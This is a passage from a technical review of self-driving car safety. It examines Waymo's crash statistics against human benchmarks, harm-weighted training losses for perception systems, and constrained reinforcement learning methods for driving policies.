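If the target is the human death rate and the good value is a tenth of it, an assessor who starts out 90% confident in the good value reaches 95% confidence in the target after about 76 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts out 50% confident needs 300 million, and one who starts out 10% confident needs more than 500 million.

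The method therefore saves mileage only if the assessor can justify a high starting confidence. This is hard for learned components, which have no readable code to serve as evidence. After a death, the assessor must also justify a minimum failure rate, because otherwise the most pessimistic assumption is that a good system never fails, which the death has ruled out. Simulation can produce rare events much faster than road driving, but somebody has to show that the simulator is realistic.

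### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. At those rates, its cars had about 180 such crashes, and average human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. If the human figure is right, random variation in Waymo's count leaves a range of roughly 79% to 85% for the reduction.

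The human figure comes from police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo's analysts give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and they adjust for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, people never report to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%.

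The improvement varies a great deal by type of crash:

| Crashes with an injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's total. They fell by only 48%, probably because careful driving can do little to prevent another driver from hitting the car from behind.

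Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues covered 7.1 million miles up to October 2023 and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was based on only about three crashes. By January 2025 the company had data from 56.7 million miles, enough to compare separate crash types. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) reports a 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types showed a statistically significant increase.

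### Who chose the benchmark

Waymo's staff did most of this work, so an outside check matters. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Rise of the machines*. They read the crash reports that companies must file with the US regulator, and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This removed 78% of the 736 crashes in their sample. Of the rest, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, which had driven about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with an interval of 60% to 75%, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower.

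That is almost exactly Waymo's 82%, but the agreement is partly luck, because two differences between the analyses offset each other. The IIHS researchers used a human rate of 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, less than half of Waymo's benchmark, but they also counted fewer crashes against Waymo. For San Francisco, their human rate is 1.27 and Waymo's is 6.71. The human rates differ partly because the IIHS researchers used the whole urban area and made no allowance for unreported crashes, whereas Waymo's analysts give more weight to the dense districts where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's advantage is large either way, but its size depends heavily on the benchmark. In San Francisco, its injury crash rate is 76% below the human rate on the IIHS figures and 90% below on Waymo's.

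The IIHS study also has weaknesses. Its mileage figures for Waymo come from Waymo, because federal rules do not require companies to report mileage. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, their crash rates are unknown. The crash descriptions also come from the companies and may be slanted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read such descriptions from all the operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model concluded this from the descriptions in only 7.

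Jang avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of their rates. In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. For human drivers as a group, the two numbers are equal because every such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. The result relies on recorded points of contact, so slanted descriptions of the crashes do not affect it. But most of the cars were Waymo's, and the method cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

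Critics can also object that the average driver is too easy a comparison. Some human crashes involve old cars or drunk drivers, while a robotaxi competes with professional drivers in fairly new vehicles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study that addresses the part of this objection about vehicle age. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent models, it had 86% and 90% fewer, so newer cars explain very little of the difference.

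Automated cars are harder to compare with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used data on Uber and other ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. It found that automated test cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as the human drivers, a less favorable result than Waymo's comparisons. But the study had only about a million driverless Waymo miles, too few to learn much about injuries. Waymo maintains that no public data allow a proper comparison with ride-hail drivers across different crash severities, and that objection stands until someone publishes such data.

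### Empty cars, new software and other roads

A crash is less likely to injure somebody if the car is empty, and Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's cars in reportable driverless crashes were empty. In Jang's analysis, 28% of fairly serious crashes injured somebody when the car was driverless, compared with 66% when a human was driving. The figure for driverless cars with passengers was 44%, and Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars.

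This is less damaging than it sounds, because it concerns the share of crashes that hurt someone, not the number of crashes. If every Waymo car had carried passengers and Waymo's injury rate had risen in proportion to Jang's figures, the 82% reduction would shrink to about 72%. Waymo also makes the good point that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle are also down by 82%.

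Empty cars also add traffic, which matters if the target is less harm overall. At 18% of the human crash rate, a robotaxi could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased, so driving half its miles empty would not cancel the benefit. Waymo's argument that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes gets this arithmetic wrong. However, a ride that replaces a train journey removes no human driving, so it adds a little risk. The net effect depends on what passengers would have done otherwise, which the crash data do not include.

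The record also pools miles from every version of Waymo's software since driverless service began. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent, and that splitting them up would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. Both points are true, but they do not show that the latest version is as safe as the average of its predecessors, and each update makes the older miles weaker evidence.

The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Teoh and colleagues say that their findings may not apply to new cities or other companies. In Austin, the newest city in their study, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human one, though the sample was too small for the difference to mean much.

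### What the record shows about deaths

The IIHS researchers found no fatal crash involving an automated car in their data, which end in 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This rate counts drivers involved, not people killed, so it is not comparable with the 1.09 above.) At that rate, human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over Waymo's 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of none. The absence of fatal crashes was therefore very weak evidence of safety.

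At the human rate, a fleet would be expected to have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, and one with no more than one fatal crash could claim a statistically significant improvement. But even if Waymo's true rate were 80% below the human one, it would have only about a two-in-three chance of having so few. This fits with Waymo's statement that it does not yet have enough miles to report deaths separately.

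The Waymo study reports about three crashes in which somebody was seriously injured or killed, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, and the count leaves out cases where Waymo could not obtain a police report in time. Serious injuries and deaths have many of the same causes, so the result is encouraging about deaths. It does not prove that driverless cars cause fewer deaths, because they could in principle have rare failures that are unusually deadly.

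### Whether to wait for something better

A 2017 RAND study used a model to compare releasing driverless cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much better ones. According to Waymo's summary, early release prevented more harm. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, similarly complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

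Roughly 4,000 people die each year on a tenth of US driving. If driverless cars that are 10% safer took over that share, they would save 400 lives a year, or 4,000 over ten years. Releasing them early is clearly better than waiting those ten years for cars that are 90% safer, provided the better cars arrive on the same date either way.

But early release might change that date, because experience on the road could bring the better cars sooner or a scandal could delay them. Since those cars would save 3,600 lives a year, a delay of little more than a year would wipe out the whole gain. This is a real possibility, as Teoh and colleagues observe that two notorious crashes were enough to shut down Uber's and Cruise's programmes.

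The argument also assumes we know the cars are 10% safer. Showing that for deaths would take 51 billion miles of driving by Kalra and Paddock's formula. Without that evidence, a regulator asked to approve such a car could not tell whether it was slightly safer or slightly more dangerous. Waymo's cars avoid this problem for injuries because the measured improvement is so large, but companies that do not publish their mileage cannot use Waymo's result as evidence for their own cars.

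Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that fewer crashes overall do not excuse negligent driving in a particular case, or a shift of risk onto people such as pedestrians. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) take a similar view in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, written for Mobileye, a company that sells driving systems. They require the average time between failures to be at least as long as for human drivers. They also require the system to eliminate unreasonable risk, and the developer to be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable.

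A good average is not enough, because it can hide a serious fault. If a software fault had caused 50 extra injury crashes beside stopped school buses, Waymo's total would have risen from about 180 to 230, and its reduction in injury crashes would have fallen from 82% to 77%. The average would still look excellent, but no court would accept it as a defence for hitting children. A human driver likewise cannot excuse running a red light by citing thirty years without a crash.

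The second condition is weak because it relies on the word "unreasonable". Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua admit that defining the boundary rigorously is one of the difficult parts. An overly strict definition would keep life-saving cars off the road, and a lax one would let a developer approve its own failures. Requiring developers to publish the boundary at least lets outsiders challenge it.

The two conditions conflict less once cars are in service, because a company can correct a specific danger without withdrawing the fleet, as Waymo did after the flooded-road incident. Its good average crash record was a reason to keep the cars running elsewhere, but it did not make driving into deep water acceptable. Waymo does not treat that record as proof that its cars are safe enough. It makes that judgement before each release, when the new software has no record on the road.

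## Training perception to avoid the errors that cause harm

Before a release, developers can influence which errors the new software makes. Suppose a detector finds 990 of 1,000 pedestrians. Its recall, the share of real objects it finds, is 99%, but the ten people it misses are the only ones in the car's path. A second detector finds nine of those ten and misses 39 of the others, most of them on distant pavements, so its recall is 96%. Nearly everyone would consider the second detector safer, despite its lower recall.

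Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, prefers the first detector. A harm-weighted loss multiplies the loss on each example by a weight $w_i$:

$$R_w(h) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, L(h(x_i), y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If missing a pedestrian in the car's path counts as 20 and missing anyone else counts as 1, the first detector's misses add up to 200 and the second's to 59. The second detector has the lower total whenever the weight on pedestrians in the path is above 4.3. In training, a pedestrian with a weight of 20 affects the network's parameters as much as 20 pedestrians with a weight of 1. The weights matter only when the network cannot get everything right, because a network with no loss on any training image has no weighted loss either.

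The price is false alarms. Suppose a dark smudge in the car's path has a 5% chance of being a pedestrian. After training with the usual classification loss, an ideal network would report 5%. With a weight of 20 on real pedestrians in that position, it would report

$$\frac{20 \times 0.05}{20 \times 0.05 + 0.95} \approx 51\%$$

A car that brakes when the detector's output reaches 50% would now brake for smudges that turn out to be nothing 19 times out of 20. That may be the right choice on a quiet street, but the 51% output is no longer a calibrated probability, and the planner should not use it as one.

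### Which misses are dangerous

One way to decide which objects get the high weights is to rank them by collision risk. *Risk Ranked Recall* (Bansal, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses three ranks and measures recall separately for each. It considers only collisions that could happen within the time the car needs to stop, which is about two seconds at 30 mph on the paper's assumptions. An object poses an imminent risk if it and the car would collide within that time at their present speeds and headings. It poses a potential risk if they could collide under the worst combination of speeding up, braking and turning, with accelerations of up to 7.5 m/s². Every other object falls into the lowest rank. The ranks do not depend on the type of object, because a car should not hit unidentified objects either.

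The model classified 952 of the 27,973 labelled objects in Waymo's public recordings as potential risks and none as imminent risks. Ordinary recall on these recordings therefore mostly measures how well a detector finds objects the car could not have hit within the time considered.

### A loss that depends on each pedestrian's danger

Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, build a similar ranking into training. They give each pedestrian a criticality score $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Two-thirds of the score depends on time to collision, which they take as the earliest moment when the region the car could reach overlaps the region the pedestrian could reach. The other third depends on distance, because a slow car can reach few positions and a pedestrian right in front of it would otherwise appear safe.

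The score then enters the focal loss, which is common in object detection:

$$FL_\kappa = -\alpha\,(1-p)^{\gamma-\kappa}\,\log p$$

Here $p$ is the network's confidence in the correct answer, $\alpha$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is 2. With $\kappa = 0$ this is the ordinary focal loss. Its factor $(1-p)^2$ shrinks the loss on easy examples so that they do not outweigh the hard ones. A higher $\kappa$ reduces the exponent, so the loss shrinks less.

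With $\kappa = 1$, a pedestrian counts $1/(1-p)$ times as much as under the ordinary focal loss, where $p$ is the network's confidence. That is ten times as much at 90% confidence but only 1.1 times as much at 10%. The method therefore mainly maintains the training weight of critical pedestrians whom the detector has nearly learned to find, and adds little for those it misses completely.

The researchers tested it on front-camera images from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, with two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS. They counted pedestrians as critical if they were within 20 metres and 1.7 seconds of a possible collision. Recall for critical pedestrians rose from 88.1% with the ordinary focal loss to 90.6% for RetinaNet, and from 91.8% to 95.0% for FCOS. Average precision, a standard measure that reflects both misses and false alarms, fell by no more than 0.002 on a scale from 0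 to 1. Lowering the exponent for every pedestrian instead cut FCOS's recall for critical pedestrians to 83.0%.

But the test images contained only 159 critical pedestrians, so the improvement amounts to four more pedestrians detected by one detector and five more by the other. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Lyssenko and colleagues also did not test the detectors in closed loop, where a detector's output controls the vehicle and so affects the images it receives next.

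### Boxes in the wrong place

A detector can also find an obstacle but misjudge its position. Three-dimensional detectors draw a box around each object, and researchers usually grade the box by intersection over union, which is the volume the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total volume they cover together. A box that puts a lorry a metre too close gets the same grade as one that puts it a metre too far away, though only the second error makes the car brake late.

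Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, propose a score based on "uncompromising spatial constraints", which require the predicted box, seen from the car, to cover the whole object and be no farther away than it. The score multiplies the share of the object that the box covers in the car's view by a distance ratio capped at 1, so placing the box too far away lowers the ratio but placing it too near does not. If a lorry is 20 metres away, a box at 21 metres gives a ratio of about 0.95, and a box at 19 metres gives a ratio of 1.

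The training loss is simpler than the score and has no distance term. It gives a weight of 0.8 to an ordinary accuracy loss and 0.2 to the fraction of the object's volume that lies outside the predicted box. Without the accuracy loss, an enormous box that covered the object would have zero loss. A box of the right size raises the loss equally whether it is too far away, leaving the near side of the object uncovered, or too near by the same distance, leaving the far side uncovered. The loss therefore encourages full coverage, and only the score distinguishes boxes that are too far away.

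Further training with this loss raised a camera-based detector's average USC score on nuScenes from 75.4% to 78.5%, while the same amount of training with an ordinary loss raised it to 75.7%. The general detection score barely changed, from 50.8% to 50.9%. However, the USC score rose by less than half a percentage point for pedestrians, cars and trucks, so most of the gain must have come from other object types.

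The researchers also tested twelve versions of their detectors in a closed-loop simulation in which a pedestrian crosses in front of a car that is parking itself. Each version had 100 runs. Versions with better scores tended to have fewer collisions. The correlation was 0.70 for the usual accuracy measure, 0.81 for the nuScenes detection score and 0.93 for a combination of that score with USC. These figures are too uncertain to establish that the combined score predicts collisions best, because there were only twelve versions and ten of them were variants of the same detector.

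In a successor, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, put the asymmetry into the loss itself. They weight each point of the true box by

$$\left(\frac{\text{distance to the object's centre}}{\text{distance to the point}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ set to 2 or 4. For a ten-metre lorry whose centre is 20 metres ahead, $\alpha = 2$ gives the near end a weight of 1.8 and the far end 0.64, so it costs more to leave the near end uncovered.

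They added this loss to SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that detects objects and plans a path in one network. With $\alpha = 4$, the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, and the ordinary detection score fell from 52.4% to 51.5%. This is the best evidence so far that weighting errors in perception can improve driving decisions. But nuScenes consists of recordings, so other road users did not react to the planned path, and the path did not affect the model's later inputs.

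The same weighting is useful for evaluating perception systems. Liao and colleagues examined a system in which lidar sensors at an intersection share what they detect with a car. Adding the roadside lidar improved detection from 57.0% to 67.5% by the ordinary measure, but only from 55.1% to 55.8% when errors on the near side of objects counted for more. The shared system found more objects but tended to place them slightly too far from the car, which a developer using only the ordinary measure would not have noticed.

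### Where a detection changes the outcome

Distance and time to collision are rough guides to danger. An object can be so close that detecting it no longer helps. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, therefore weight a situation by how much a detection would change what happens next. They simulate the whole system, treating each perception error as if it were a decision, and calculate the expected future cost $\rho(s, \epsilon)$ of making error $\epsilon$ in situation $s$. The weight is the cost of the worst error minus the cost of no error:

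$$w(s) = \max_\epsilon \rho(s,\epsilon) - \rho(s,0)$$

Here is an invented example with two aircraft on a collision course:

| Time until they meet | Collision risk if missed now | Collision risk if detected now | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 3% | 2% | 1 |
| 15 seconds | 60% | 5% | 55 |
| 2 seconds | 100% | 99% | 1 |

The weight is highest when there is just enough time to act. With 40 seconds left, there will be other chances to detect the other aircraft, and with 2 seconds left, it is too late.

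Developers can apply the method by adding $\rho$ to the training loss, which discourages errors in the dangerous direction, or by using $w(s)$ to decide which situations to collect more training images of. The researchers show the effect of direction with a pendulum that a motor keeps upright. If the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians and the camera system reads 0.4, the motor still pushes the right way. A reading of 0 is wrong by the same amount, but the motor then does nothing and the pendulum may fall.

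The main test ran a camera system trained to spot other aircraft in closed loop through 1,000 simulated encounters, each of which would have ended in a near-collision without evasive action. The baseline had learned from 10,000 simulated images with the other aircraft placed evenly across the field of view. Adding the risk term to the loss reduced near-collisions only slightly. Choosing the images by weight reduced them by 33%, and doing both reduced them by 37%. Choosing the images plausibly helped more because new images of critical situations contain information that a heavier weight on old images cannot supply.

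The researchers counted only missed aircraft as a collision risk and treated false alarms as a matter of efficiency. They also assumed that errors depend only on the current situation, but many self-driving cars track objects over time, so an early mistake can lead to later ones, as happened in Tempe. Corso and colleagues note that the method does not guarantee safety and that systems built with it still need separate testing.

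### Feedback from simulated driving

Another way to obtain the weights is to use the detector in a simulated car and penalise what goes wrong. A rulebook is a list of driving rules, each with a formula that scores how badly a drive violates it. A score of zero means that the car followed the rule.

Tan, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing System-level Safety in Autonomous Driving via Feedback Learning*, used three rules: do not hit pedestrians, do not hit anything else, and keep a steady speed at a certain distance from objects. Their simulation took a single nuScenes image, froze everything in it and moved the car straight ahead. After ordinary training, they trained the detector further on the violation scores alone. Violations fell in 24 of 50 test scenes and rose in none, and 15 of the 26 unchanged scenes had no violations to begin with. Average precision fell from 0.574 to 0.511,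 more than in any of the studies above. Part of that loss may have come from leaving out most of the usual random alterations to the images in the second round of training.

Combining the violation scores with the ordinary loss preserved more accuracy, at 0.533, but was less safe: 19 scenes improved and five got worse.

That approach needs a simulator and controller through which the training algorithm can trace the effect of every small change, and realistic simulators rarely allow this. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) avoids the requirement by treating the detector as a reinforcement learner. The image is the situation, the boxes are the actions, and the violation scores determine the reward. The paper uses the driving simulator CARLA and four rules covering collisions, clearance, unnecessary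 braking and progress. When a wrong box contributes to a violation, the training procedure replaces it with the correct box and weights the correction by the violation score. This is in effect a harm-weighted loss whose weights come from simulated drives.

They trained in clear weather and tested in closed loop on a different map, in clear weather and in fog. The baseline was the same detector trained with a reward for ordinary accuracy:

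| Reward in training | Violations, clear | Violations, fog | Accuracy on objects ahead in the car's lane, clear | Accuracy on other objects, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 105.6 | 479.3 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Rule violations | 76.5 | 129.4 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Both | 102.3 | 164.0 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The violation reward made the detector more accurate on the objects that the rules cover and somewhat less accurate on others. The large improvement in fog is remarkable because the detector never trained in fog. But it trained on only about 17 minutes of simulated driving, and in clear weather the combined reward barely reduced violations, even though it made the detector much more accurate on objects in the car's lane. Either that accuracy is a poor guide to safe driving or the scores are noisy, and more test drives would help show which.

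### Accuracy targets for each scenario

The National Academies want each data set for scenario-based development to state how severe the harm could be in each scenario. Nobody knows exactly how often each scenario will occur in use, so the developer would also specify a range of possible mixes. The trained component would have to keep its risk below a tolerated level for every mix in that range. With $q_s$ as the share of scenario $s$, $e_s$ as the error rate in it, $h_s$ as the harm per error and $T$ as the tolerated risk, the condition is

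$$\sum_s q_s\, e_s\, h_s \le T \quad \text{for every mix } q \text{ in the range}$$

Each scenario therefore needs its own accuracy target. Suppose a missed pedestrian causes 1 unit of harm on average on a slow street by day and 5 on a fast road at night, and the tolerated risk is 0.02 units per pedestrian. If any mix of the two is possible, including driving only at night, each scenario has to meet the limit alone, so the detector may miss 2% of pedestrians by day but only 0.4% at night. If the developer can show that at most a fifth of the pedestrians encountered will be on fast roads at night, and the detector misses 1% by day, it may miss up to 1.2% at night. A narrow operational design domain makes training easier, but these targets hold only while the fleet stays within the assumed mix.

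This is still a research proposal. The National Academies point out that few safety-critical applications have any public data sets, let alone ones with scenarios and severities.

The proposal is closely related to distributionally robust training, which also starts from a range of mixes but looks for the detector with the lowest worst-case loss:

$$\min_h \max_{q} \sum_s q_s\, R_s(h)$$

where $R_s(h)$ is the average loss in scenario $s$. A typical algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the mix on which the current detector does worst, and then trains the detector on that mix. If the losses measure harm, the result can be compared with the tolerated risk, and if even the best worst case exceeds it, the developer needs a better detector or a narrower range.

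Training a detector for a wide range of conditions can worsen its performance in common ones. Including blizzards in the range for a fleet in Phoenix, for example, may make the detector perform worse in sunshine. The National Academies warn that a single robust model may be extremely conservative, and suggest mixing several models or switching between them as conditions change. The car would then have to recognise the conditions correctly.

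### Training for the worst few percent

A developer can also protect against bad outcomes without naming scenarios. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst outcomes. In the notation of Corso and colleagues, $\text{VaR}_\alpha(X)$ is the smallest value that the cost $X$ stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$, and

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}[X \mid X \ge \text{VaR}_\alpha(X)]$$

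At $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it approaches the worst case.

Suppose two detectors each go through 100 simulated emergencies, and harm is measured by impact speed. With the first, the car stops in time in 94 cases and hits something at 40 km/h in the other six. With the second, the car brakes a little late in 60 cases and hits the obstacle at 5 km/h.

| | Average cost | CVaR at 95% |
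|---|---|---|
| First detector | 2.4 | 40 |
| Second detector | 3.0 | 5 |

The average favours the first detector. The average over the worst 5% strongly favours the second, and so would most pedestrians.

CVaR is itself a distributionally robust objective. It equals the highest average loss that can result from changing the probabilities of the outcomes, as long as no outcome becomes more than $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as likely as before. At the 95% level this limit is 20, the same as the weight in the example that opened this section. Here, though, the algorithm gives the extra weight to whichever cases currently have the highest loss, so nobody chooses them in advance.

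This works only if the cost measures harm. With an ordinary loss, the worst 5% of training images may be faint figures on the horizon or mislabeled pictures, and training would concentrate on those. Tails also contain little data, since the worst 5% of 10,000 images is 500 images and the worst 0.1% is ten.

### What the weights assume

Nearly all of these methods rely on a model of what happens after an error, and the model can be wrong. Bansal and colleagues object to basing weights on a particular planner, because such weights carry over the planner's biases and mix collision avoidance with progress towards a destination. For example, Uber's planner in Tempe assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Risk-driven design using that planner could have given a low weight to recognising the woman the car struck as a pedestrian, and training would then not have made the detector better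 at it. Fan and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming a controller that breaks no rules when perception is perfect, which is a strong assumption for a controller on a real street.

One reply is to use physics alone, as in risk-ranked recall. This needs no planner, but a worst-case model treats a pedestrian waiting at the kerb much like one about to step off it. Another reply is that the weights can be rough. When Lyssenko and colleagues dropped time to collision and used only distance, recall for critical pedestrians stayed the same for both detectors, though each produced more false alarms. If a measure as crude as distance can maintain recall, an imperfect crash model may not matter much. However, this evidence comes from the same 159 pedestrians.

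False alarms get too little attention in this work, though braking hard on a busy road for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a rear-end crash. Bansal and colleagues argue that a detector that reports nonexistent obstacles may be useless for driving but is still safe, which is true for a parked car but not for one in traffic. A complete harm-weighted loss would also need to weight false detections by the car's speed and the traffic behind it.

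The lack of data on rare scenarios is harder to overcome. Weighting can't help with a case that is missing from the data, and the Waymo recordings contained no imminent collisions. When there are only a few examples, weighting them heavily makes training depend too much on them. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, 1,000 examples in which ten have a weight of 20 and the rest a weight of 1 are equivalent to only about 284 equally weighted examples. The common solution is to simulate more examples, and the aircraft study supports this, since choosing better images helped far more than changing the loss. But the test encounters in that study were also simulated, so the benefit has yet to be shown with a real camera.

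Hazards that nobody anticipated get no weight. A crash model that identifies objects on a collision course would have given no weight to the legs of the woman under the Cruise car in San Francisco, because the collision had already happened. Bansal and colleagues address part of the problem by ignoring object types, so an overturned trailer counts as soon as it is in the way, provided someone labelled it in the training data. For hazards this approach misses, the National Academies call for a continuous loop in which developers collect data on each new kind of object, retrain the detector and adjust the planner. This helps with later encounters, but on the first one the car has to detect that something is unfamiliar and slow down.

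## Training driving policies under safety constraints

Once a car has detected something in its path, its policy determines whether it brakes, steers or carries on. Policies learn by copying human drivers, by trial and error, or both.

Imitation learning trains a driving policy on recordings of people driving. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to give a high probability to what the driver did in each recorded situation. This works well in ordinary traffic, but careful drivers rarely get into dangerous situations, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. A small steering error can take the car to a position not found in the data, where the next error is likely to be larger. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at Waymo found that even 30 million examples were not enough for complex driving. They then altered the recorded drives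 to create collisions and departures from the road, added losses that penalised these events, and used the resulting policy to drive a real car.

In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and each action earns a number called a reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The aim is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total

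$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. The policy meets the consequences of its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them. But it learns only what the reward measures, so somebody has to decide how many points a crash should cost.

### Why a crash penalty is fragile

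Suppose training can produce three policies, with unrealistically high crash rates to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Policy | Reward for progress per trip | Crashes per trip | Total, penalty 100 | Total, penalty 200 | Total, penalty 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 10 | 0.05 | 5 | 0 | −10 |
| Careful | 6 | 0.02 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A penalty of 100 per crash produces brisk driving, 200 produces careful driving, and 400 produces a car that stays parked. If an engineer later doubles the reward for progress to shorten journeys, the same penalty of 200 produces brisk driving instead of careful driving.

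*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports the same problem with a simulated four-legged robot, which was rewarded for running in a wide circle and penalized for leaving a safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot incurred enormous penalties, and with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

An engineer can instead state how much danger is acceptable and let the algorithm find the penalty. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the possible situations, the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each next situation, and the reward. The constrained version adds a cost $c_t$, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and a limit $d$:

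$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

Reward and cost no longer need a common unit, and each of several costs can have its own limit. However, the discount factor needs care, because discounting could let a policy meet the limit by crashing late. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten decisions a second, a crash 30 seconds into a trip counts as only about 0.05 of a crash.

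### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to solve this problem turns the limit back into a penalty $\lambda$, but one that changes during training:

1. Drive many simulated trips with the current policy and measure the average cost.
2. Improve the policy, using the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if the cost was above the limit and lower it if the cost was below: $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d))$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change.
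4. Repeat.

Suppose the algorithm chooses among the three policies above, with a limit of 0.03 crashes per trip, $\alpha = 1{,}000$ and a starting penalty $\lambda$ of 100, and each round of training finds the best policy for the current penalty. Brisk driving is 0.02 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by 20 a round until it reaches 140, where careful driving becomes the best policy. Careful driving is 0.01 under the limit, so $\lambda$ falls to 130 and brisk driving becomes the best policy again. From then on, the algorithm repeats a cycle of one brisk round and two careful ones. The average over each cycle is exactly 0.03 crashes per trip, but the policy exceeds the limit in a third of the rounds.

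Real training changes the policy more gradually, but the penalty can still lag behind it. In the experiments by Achiam and colleagues, the four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run. Its safety cost then jumped, because $\lambda$ had settled at a level that suited a slower robot. When they started $\lambda$ at 1,000 for a simpler robot, it stayed within the limit but lost much of its reward.

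### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues' own method calculates the penalty afresh at every update. It first runs the current policy and estimates how a small change $x$ in the policy's parameters would affect the reward (the gradient $g$) and the cost (the gradient $b$). It then solves

$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad (J_C(\pi) - d) + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^\top H x \le \delta$$

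The first condition keeps the predicted cost within the limit. The second keeps the new policy's behaviour close to the old one's, because the estimates come from trips driven by the old policy and are reliable only for similar policies. The matrix $H$ measures how quickly behaviour changes as the parameters do. The algorithm then shrinks the parameter change until both conditions hold on the sampled trips. If no permitted change would bring the cost within the limit, it takes the step that reduces the cost fastest.

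The method comes with a theorem about how far one update can overshoot:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost that letting the new policy make a single decision could cause in any situation. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the theorem allows the expected cost to exceed its limit by about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. Even if $\epsilon$ were 0.001, that would be 1.4 crashes per trip above the limit, so the theorem is useless as a guarantee for a car.

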